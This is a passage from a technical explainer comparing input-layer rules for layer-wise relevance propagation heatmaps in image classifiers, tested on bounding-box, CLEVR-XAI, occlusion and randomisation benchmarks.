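| Flat, first layer only | Every pixel in an active filter's window | Slight blur, and grids when windows overlap unevenly | Every marked pixel affected the output |
| Flat, many layers | The region that the higher layers used | Smooth patches without detail | The network used the object's overall shape and ignored its texture |

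## What tests show about the choice of input rule

Testing an input rule requires changing it while keeping the other layers' rules fixed. Kohlbrenner and colleagues did this for the flat rule, explaining VGG-16's outputs for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and CaffeNet's outputs for about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007. A Pascal VOC image can show several kinds of object, so counting each class in each image separately gives about 15,000 cases.

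### Relevance inside the object's box

Both collections include bounding boxes, which are rectangles that mark where the objects are. The score is the fraction of the positive relevance that falls inside the box:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}$$

Negative pixels count in neither sum. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly scores well if the object fills the picture, so a second score divides by the fraction of the image that the box covers:

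$$\mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

Here S_in and S_tot are the areas of the box and the image. An even heatmap has a μ_w of 1. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains 60% of the positive relevance, μ is 0.6 and μ_w is 2.4, out of a possible 4. Small boxes can reach much higher values than large ones, so they have more weight in the average.

The heatmaps in the comparison use the basic rule in the fully connected layers. The convolutional layers use a rule with a setting α, which treats positive and negative contributions separately:

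$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^{+}}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^{+}} + (1-\alpha) \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^{-}}{\sum_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j})^{-}} \right) R_j$$

With α = 1, only positive contributions count, as in the z-plus rule. With α = 2, the inputs that raised a neuron's sum share twice its relevance, and the inputs that lowered the sum share the negative of its relevance. The versions without the flat rule also use the αβ-rule for the pixels.

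| Images and network | α | μ without flat | μ with flat | μ_w without flat | μ_w with flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | 1 | 0.539 | 0.535 | 2.664 | 2.598 |
| Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | 2 | 0.504 | 0.532 | 2.475 | 2.716 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 1.704 | 1.704 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 2 | 0.693 | 0.714 | 1.797 | 1.902 |

An even heatmap has a μ of 0.322 on Pascal VOC and 0.547 on ImageNet. (The values of 0.693 and 1.797 are probably, but not certainly, the right ones for the last row. The published ImageNet results give two rows the same label, and the other candidate has 0.706 and 1.702. The flat rule raises both scores on either reading.)

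The flat rule helps when α is 2. When α is 1, it makes no difference on ImageNet and slightly lowers the scores on Pascal VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues emphasise that the combination of rules matters more than fine-tuning any one of them, and the Pascal VOC results support this. Using the α = 1 rule in every layer gives a μ_w of 1.486, and changing the fully connected layers to the basic rule raises it to 2.664, a far larger change than any in the table.

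### Why the flat rule helps only one setting

The results probably differ because the rules treat signs differently. The basic rule in the upper layers gives some first-layer neurons negative relevance. If such a neuron has a relevance of −1, the α = 2 rule gives −2 to the pixels that raised its sum and +1 to the pixels that lowered it, so some pixels receive positive relevance from a neuron that counted against the class. The flat rule and the α = 1 rule pass on only negative relevance from this neuron.

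Suppose the neurons over an object have positive relevances that add up to 3 and negative relevances that add up to −1, while those over the background have totals of 1 and −1. If no windows overlap, the flat rule and the α = 1 rule both give μ = 0.75. Under the α = 2 rule, the object has 6 + 1 = 7 units of positive relevance and the background has 2 + 1 = 3, so μ falls to 0.7.

On this account, the experiment is stronger evidence that the α = 2 rule is unsuitable for pixels than that the flat rule is especially good. It did not test the w-squared or box rules, although Kohlbrenner and colleagues mention the box rule as an alternative for the input layer.

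### What a bounding box can measure

The score is based on the assumption that the network relied on the object. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the box around the object or everything outside it with average colours and recorded how far the network's score for the correct class fell. It fell further on average when the object was covered, especially if the object was small. This supports the assumption for the collections as a whole, but an individual prediction may still depend on the background, in which case an accurate heatmap would get a low score.

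Boxes are also large compared with the filters. A box that covers a quarter of VGG-16's input measures 112 by 112 pixels. Of the 12,996 first-layer windows that touch it, 896 (7%) cross its edge. Apart from cancellation where windows overlap, the flat and α = 1 rules can give different scores only because of these windows. With CaffeNet's 11-pixel filters, about 30% of the windows that touch a box of similar size cross its edge. This fits the α = 1 results, in which the flat rule changed CaffeNet's scores slightly and VGG-16's hardly at all.

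The score does not change when relevance moves from one side of a hair to the other, or from a stroke to the gap beside it, as long as both places are in the box. It therefore cannot capture most of the differences between input rules. In the benchmark of circles and squares, where the correct answer was a set of thin outlines, adding the flat rule to a similar combination made the relevance match those outlines less closely.

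### A blur as the control

Because the flat rule smooths a heatmap, a higher score could come from the smoothing alone. Suppose every pixel of an object has a relevance of 1, and an equally large background consists of columns that alternate between 1 and −1. Half of the background pixels are positive, so μ is 2/3. Replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block centered on it leaves the object at 1, apart from its edges, but changes the background columns to −1/3 and 1/3. The background's positive relevance falls to a third, so μ rises to 6/7, although the new heatmap contains no additional information about the network.

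A suitable control would be to blur the heatmap of the rule that the flat rule replaces and then score it again. For VGG-16, the blur should average 3 by 3 pixels, because the flat rule does the same to the relevance above it. If the blurred α = 2 heatmaps also reached a μ_w of about 1.9, blurring the finished heatmap would give the same benefit as the flat rule. Kohlbrenner and colleagues did not report such a control.

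Other processing before scoring raises the same question. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, Otsuki, Iida and colleagues adapt LRP to networks with skip connections, using the z-plus rule for the convolutions. They found that relevance concentrated too much in irrelevant regions, so they rounded the heatmap to eight levels to even out the relevance. Their scores reflect the combined effect of the propagation rules and the rounding. Rounding also gives many pixels the same value, which affects tests that rank pixels by relevance.

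### A benchmark with exact outlines

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) use a finer test to compare the box rule with the z-plus rule at the input layer. Their test uses CLEVR-XAI, a visual question-answering benchmark that Sixt and Landgraf later re-examined. Its 10,000 computer-generated images each show 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A typical question asks what a particular ball is made of. The benchmark includes 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones, with masks that mark which pixels belong to the relevant objects.

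The network reduces each image to 128 by 128 pixels, and its first layer has 3 by 3 filters. At this size, a small target object covers 189 pixels on average, about the area of a 14 by 14 square. Around 44% of the first-layer windows that touch such a square cross its edge, so the input rule influences the result much more than with VGG-16 and a large bounding box.

Arras and colleagues use two scores. Mass accuracy is the fraction of the heatmap's total that lies inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. The table compares heatmaps that use the z-plus rule in every layer, a method also known as Excitation Backprop, with heatmaps that use the box rule in the input layer and the z-plus rule in all other layers.

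| Questions | Mask | Mass, z-plus | Mass, box | Rank, z-plus | Rank, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Target object | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Simple, target over 1,000 pixels | Target object | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Simple | All objects | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Complex | Objects the question singles out | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Complex | All objects | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

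The box rule has the higher mass accuracy in every row. For simple questions, it reduces the background's share of the heatmap from 10% to 4%. Its advantage in rank accuracy is smaller, disappears for large objects, and reverses for simple questions when every object counts as correct.

The grey background may explain part of the box rule's advantage. Suppose a dark object with a pixel value of 0.2 sits on a background of 0.5, and an edge filter has a weight of −1 on the object and 1 on the background. The z-plus rule gives all the relevance to the background. The box rule's q values are 0.8 for the object and 0.5 for the background, so the object gets 62%. For a bright object of 0.8 and the opposite filter, the object gets all the relevance under the z-plus rule and 62% under the box rule. If dark and bright objects are equally common, the z-plus rule therefore gives the object half of this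 relevance on average. The advantage depends on the shade of the background. On black, the z-plus rule would give both objects all of this relevance, while the box rule would give the dark one 17% and the bright one 44%. On white, the z-plus rule would give both objects none, while the box rule would give the dark one 44% and the bright one 17%.

Mass accuracy also depends on how one combines the three colour channels. Arras and colleagues chose the best of several methods for each score. For mass accuracy, they squared each channel's relevance and added the squares, which favours heatmaps with strong peaks. If an object pixel has a relevance of 3 and a background pixel has 1, the object's share of the total is 75% before squaring and 90% after. The flat rule lowers peaks, so this choice disadvantages it.

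They also tried the w-squared and flat rules at the input, but published only the scores of the best variant, so we know that the box rule scored best on this benchmark but not by how much. They selected the variant on the same questions they used for the comparison, but with about 39,000 correctly answered simple questions, chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.05. A more serious concern is that the best rule for small objects on a grey background may not be the best for photographs.

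The masks leave out shadows, which the network could use to recognise a shape. They also count relevance just outside an object as an error, although an edge filter uses pixels on both sides of the outline. Many objects overlap or stand close together, which Arras and colleagues argue makes the network less likely to rely on the empty space around them.

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, repeated the comparison with the same type of network. They also tested merging each batch normalisation layer, which rescales the activations, into the layer after it. Merging leaves the network's output unchanged but can alter the heatmap. With merged layers, the box rule raised mass accuracy from 0.70 to 0.83 for simple questions and from 0.77 to 0.86 for complex ones. Rank accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.70 for simple questions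 and from 0.62 to 0.63 for complex ones.

Without merging, however, the box rule had a rank accuracy of 0.54 for complex questions, and the z-plus rule had 0.66. Merging changes nothing at the pixels in this network, because the first normalisation layer comes after the first convolution. So how a later layer is treated can determine which input rule scores higher.

### Removing pixels in order of relevance

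Occlusion tests need no masks. One replaces the most relevant pixels, then the next most relevant, and so on, and records how quickly the network's score falls. With single pixels the procedure is called pixel-flipping, and with larger patches, region perturbation. If f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the score after k replacements, a common summary is the average drop:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right)$$

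The name stands for area over the perturbation curve, and L is the number of replacements. A higher value means the heatmap put influential pixels near the top of the order.

The value that replaces the pixels can decide which rule wins. The neuron in the running example has weights (2, −1, 1), a bias of −0.5 and an activation of 2 for the image (1, 0, 0.5). Replacing one pixel at a time lowers the activation by these amounts:

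| Replacement | First pixel (white) | Second pixel (black) | Third pixel (grey) | Rule with the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | Basic |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Box |
| White (1) | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | None |

Replacing pixels with black favours the basic rule because that rule measures contributions relative to zero, which represents black in this coding. If pixel values were centred so that zero represented an average colour, replacing pixels with that colour would also favour the basic rule. No single colour corresponds to the reference values used by the box or w-squared rule, because neither rule uses the same reference value for every pixel.

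Blurring an area instead of painting it over keeps its average colour but removes its detail. An area of uniform colour hardly changes when blurred, so a blur-based test will rate its pixels as unimportant even if the network uses their colour. Such tests therefore favour rules that put relevance on edges and textures.

Patch size also affects the results. Single-pixel tests are the most sensitive to the input rule, but scattered replacements look like noise, and the network's score may change because of the noise rather than the missing evidence. The flat rule can make this worse. In ResNet18, the first layer's filter windows overlap unevenly, so the flat rule gives every second pixel in every second row more relevance than its neighbours, and a test might remove a regular grid of dots first. The network's score could then drop quickly because of this artificial pattern, which would make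 the flat rule seem more accurate than it is.

Larger patches avoid the dots but reduce the differences between rules. With 3 by 3 filters, about 60% of the windows that touch a 9 by 9 pixel patch cross its edge, compared with 22% for a 32 by 32 pixel patch. In a vision transformer whose patches do not overlap, any two conservative input rules give each patch the same total relevance, so a test that removes exactly those patches cannot distinguish the rules.

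Pahde and colleagues' comparison on the question-answering network included a region perturbation test that replaced regions with blurred versions. Switching from the z-plus rule to the box rule at the pixels raised the average drop from 0.50 to 0.52 for simple questions and from 0.44 to 0.45 for complex ones. With merged layers, the switch raised it by 0.01 for both question types. These gains are much smaller than the 0.13 increase in mass accuracy for simple questions. The box rule evidently moved relevance onto the objects without much changing which regions the test blurred first.

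Arras and colleagues object to occlusion tests because altered images may be unlike anything in the training data, which can make the network's response unreliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise lists unrealistic replacements among the unstated choices that lead to implausible explanations. A test can at least put its result in context by including, as Arras and colleagues recommend, a random order as a lower limit and the order that lowers the score fastest, found by search, as an upper limit. For input rules, it would also be sensible to repeat the test with several replacement values and trust a ranking only if it holds for all of them.

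### A search over 2,592 settings

Instead of comparing a few fixed combinations, Pahde and colleagues also searched for good settings of the gamma rule in VGG-13. This rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ, so γ = 0 gives the basic rule and a very large γ approaches the z-plus rule. They divided the network into four groups of layers and tried six values of γ between 0 and 10 for each group, with and without merged normalisation layers:

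$$2 \cdot 6^4 = 2{,}592$$

The lowest group contains the first three convolutional layers, so the search does not test the rule at the pixel layer separately. Every setting also multiplies by the pixel value, so the search excludes the box, w-squared and flat rules. A heatmap's sensitivity to small changes in the image depended mainly on γ in the lowest group, and γ elsewhere had no effect on it. How much the heatmap changed with the class depended mostly on the fully connected layers.

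High values of γ in the lowest group of layers gave less noisy heatmaps and better scores for localisation, occlusion and sparseness. The best settings for the other groups depended on which score was used. Merging the normalisation layers also strongly affected which low-level γ did best in the occlusion test. A search like this could include the three input rules by giving the first layer its own group. With four choices for that layer (the gamma rule and the three input rules), there would be four times as many settings, or somewhat more if the first layer also had its own γ.

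### Randomising the later layers

Randomisation tests replace a network's trained weights with random ones, often starting from the last layer, and compare the heatmaps before and after. If a heatmap explains a decision, randomising the layers that made the decision should change the heatmap. Heatmaps from rules that keep only positive contributions barely change, because of the convergence that Sixt and colleagues described. To measure this convergence directly, they proposed starting from random relevances in a high layer and tracking how similar the resulting patterns become in the layers below.

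A different input rule cannot undo the convergence. Suppose R and R′ are the relevances of the first layer's neurons before and after randomising the layers above, scaled to the same total. The image and the first layer's weights have not changed, so the shares s_ij are the same in both cases. If the shares are non-negative and sum to one, then

$$\sum_i \Big| \sum_j s_{ij}(R_j - R'_j) \Big| \le \sum_j |R_j - R'_j| \sum_i s_{ij} = \sum_j |R_j - R'_j|$$

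The left side is the total difference between the two heatmaps, and the right side is the total difference one layer higher. The w-squared, flat and (with correct bounds) box rules therefore cannot increase a difference. For example, suppose neurons A and B have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 before randomisation and 0.5 each afterwards, a total difference of 0.2. The w-squared rule reduces the difference at the pixels to 0.1, and the flat rule removes it completely. The basic rule can enlarge a difference because its shares can be negative, but if the relevances above are identical, the heatmaps are identical too.

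Results from Pahde and colleagues agree with this. They measured how similar a heatmap stays when it is recomputed for a random other class (1 is the highest similarity). In the question-answering network, the z-plus rule throughout gave scores of 0.99 to 1.00, and adding the box rule at the pixels gave 0.98 to 1.00. In VGG-16, the z-plus rule throughout scored 1.00, while a combination with the basic rule in the fully connected layers scored between 0.54 and 0.57.

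### The dispute over randomisation tests

Arras and colleagues reject the conclusion that such heatmaps cannot explain a prediction. They point out that the randomisation test does not directly measure the quality of a real explanation, because nobody wants to explain a randomised network. In their benchmark, some of the methods that fail randomisation tests are among the most accurate, while Grad-CAM, which passed in earlier work, does very poorly. They suggest that the convergence might matter mainly in very deep networks, since it did not visibly harm the heatmaps of their 12-layer network.

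The re-examination by Sixt and Landgraf weakens that reply, because heatmaps from the same kind of network barely changed when used to explain a wrong answer. They also warn that if someone retrained only the final layers for a new task, the heatmap would stay the same and could not explain the new behaviour. Their finding is compatible with high mass accuracy, which only shows that a heatmap marks the right object.

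Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise using these tests to evaluate explanations, and Pahde and colleagues cite them when advising caution. Pahde and colleagues' own results give one reason for caution. When they merged normalisation layers, the heatmaps often became more concentrated on the object, which also made those for different classes more alike. A test that gives higher scores for larger differences between classes would score these heatmaps lower.

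A method that returned fresh random noise each time would easily pass a randomisation test, so passing is no evidence of accuracy. Failing by a small margin also proves little when only the later layers are randomised. The early filters still respond strongly to the same edges, and those responses feed into the new output, so even a perfect explanation should keep some of its structure. An almost identical heatmap for every class is a more serious problem, at least when the user wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

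*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that these heatmaps represent the input information the network used, rather than a score for each input. It also argues that earlier theories describe the insensitivity to random weights without predicting anything new. If the proposal is right, it would be a mistake under any input rule to read a pixel's relevance as its share of the output score.

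The input rules respond differently when the randomisation reaches the first layer. New weights there directly change the w-squared and box shares, but not the flat shares, which don't depend on the weights. The flat heatmap can still change because the neurons' relevances change, but it may change less than the others. A low score at this stage would partly reflect that the flat rule ignores the weights by design, and would not show that the trained network's flat heatmap pointed to the wrong part of the image.
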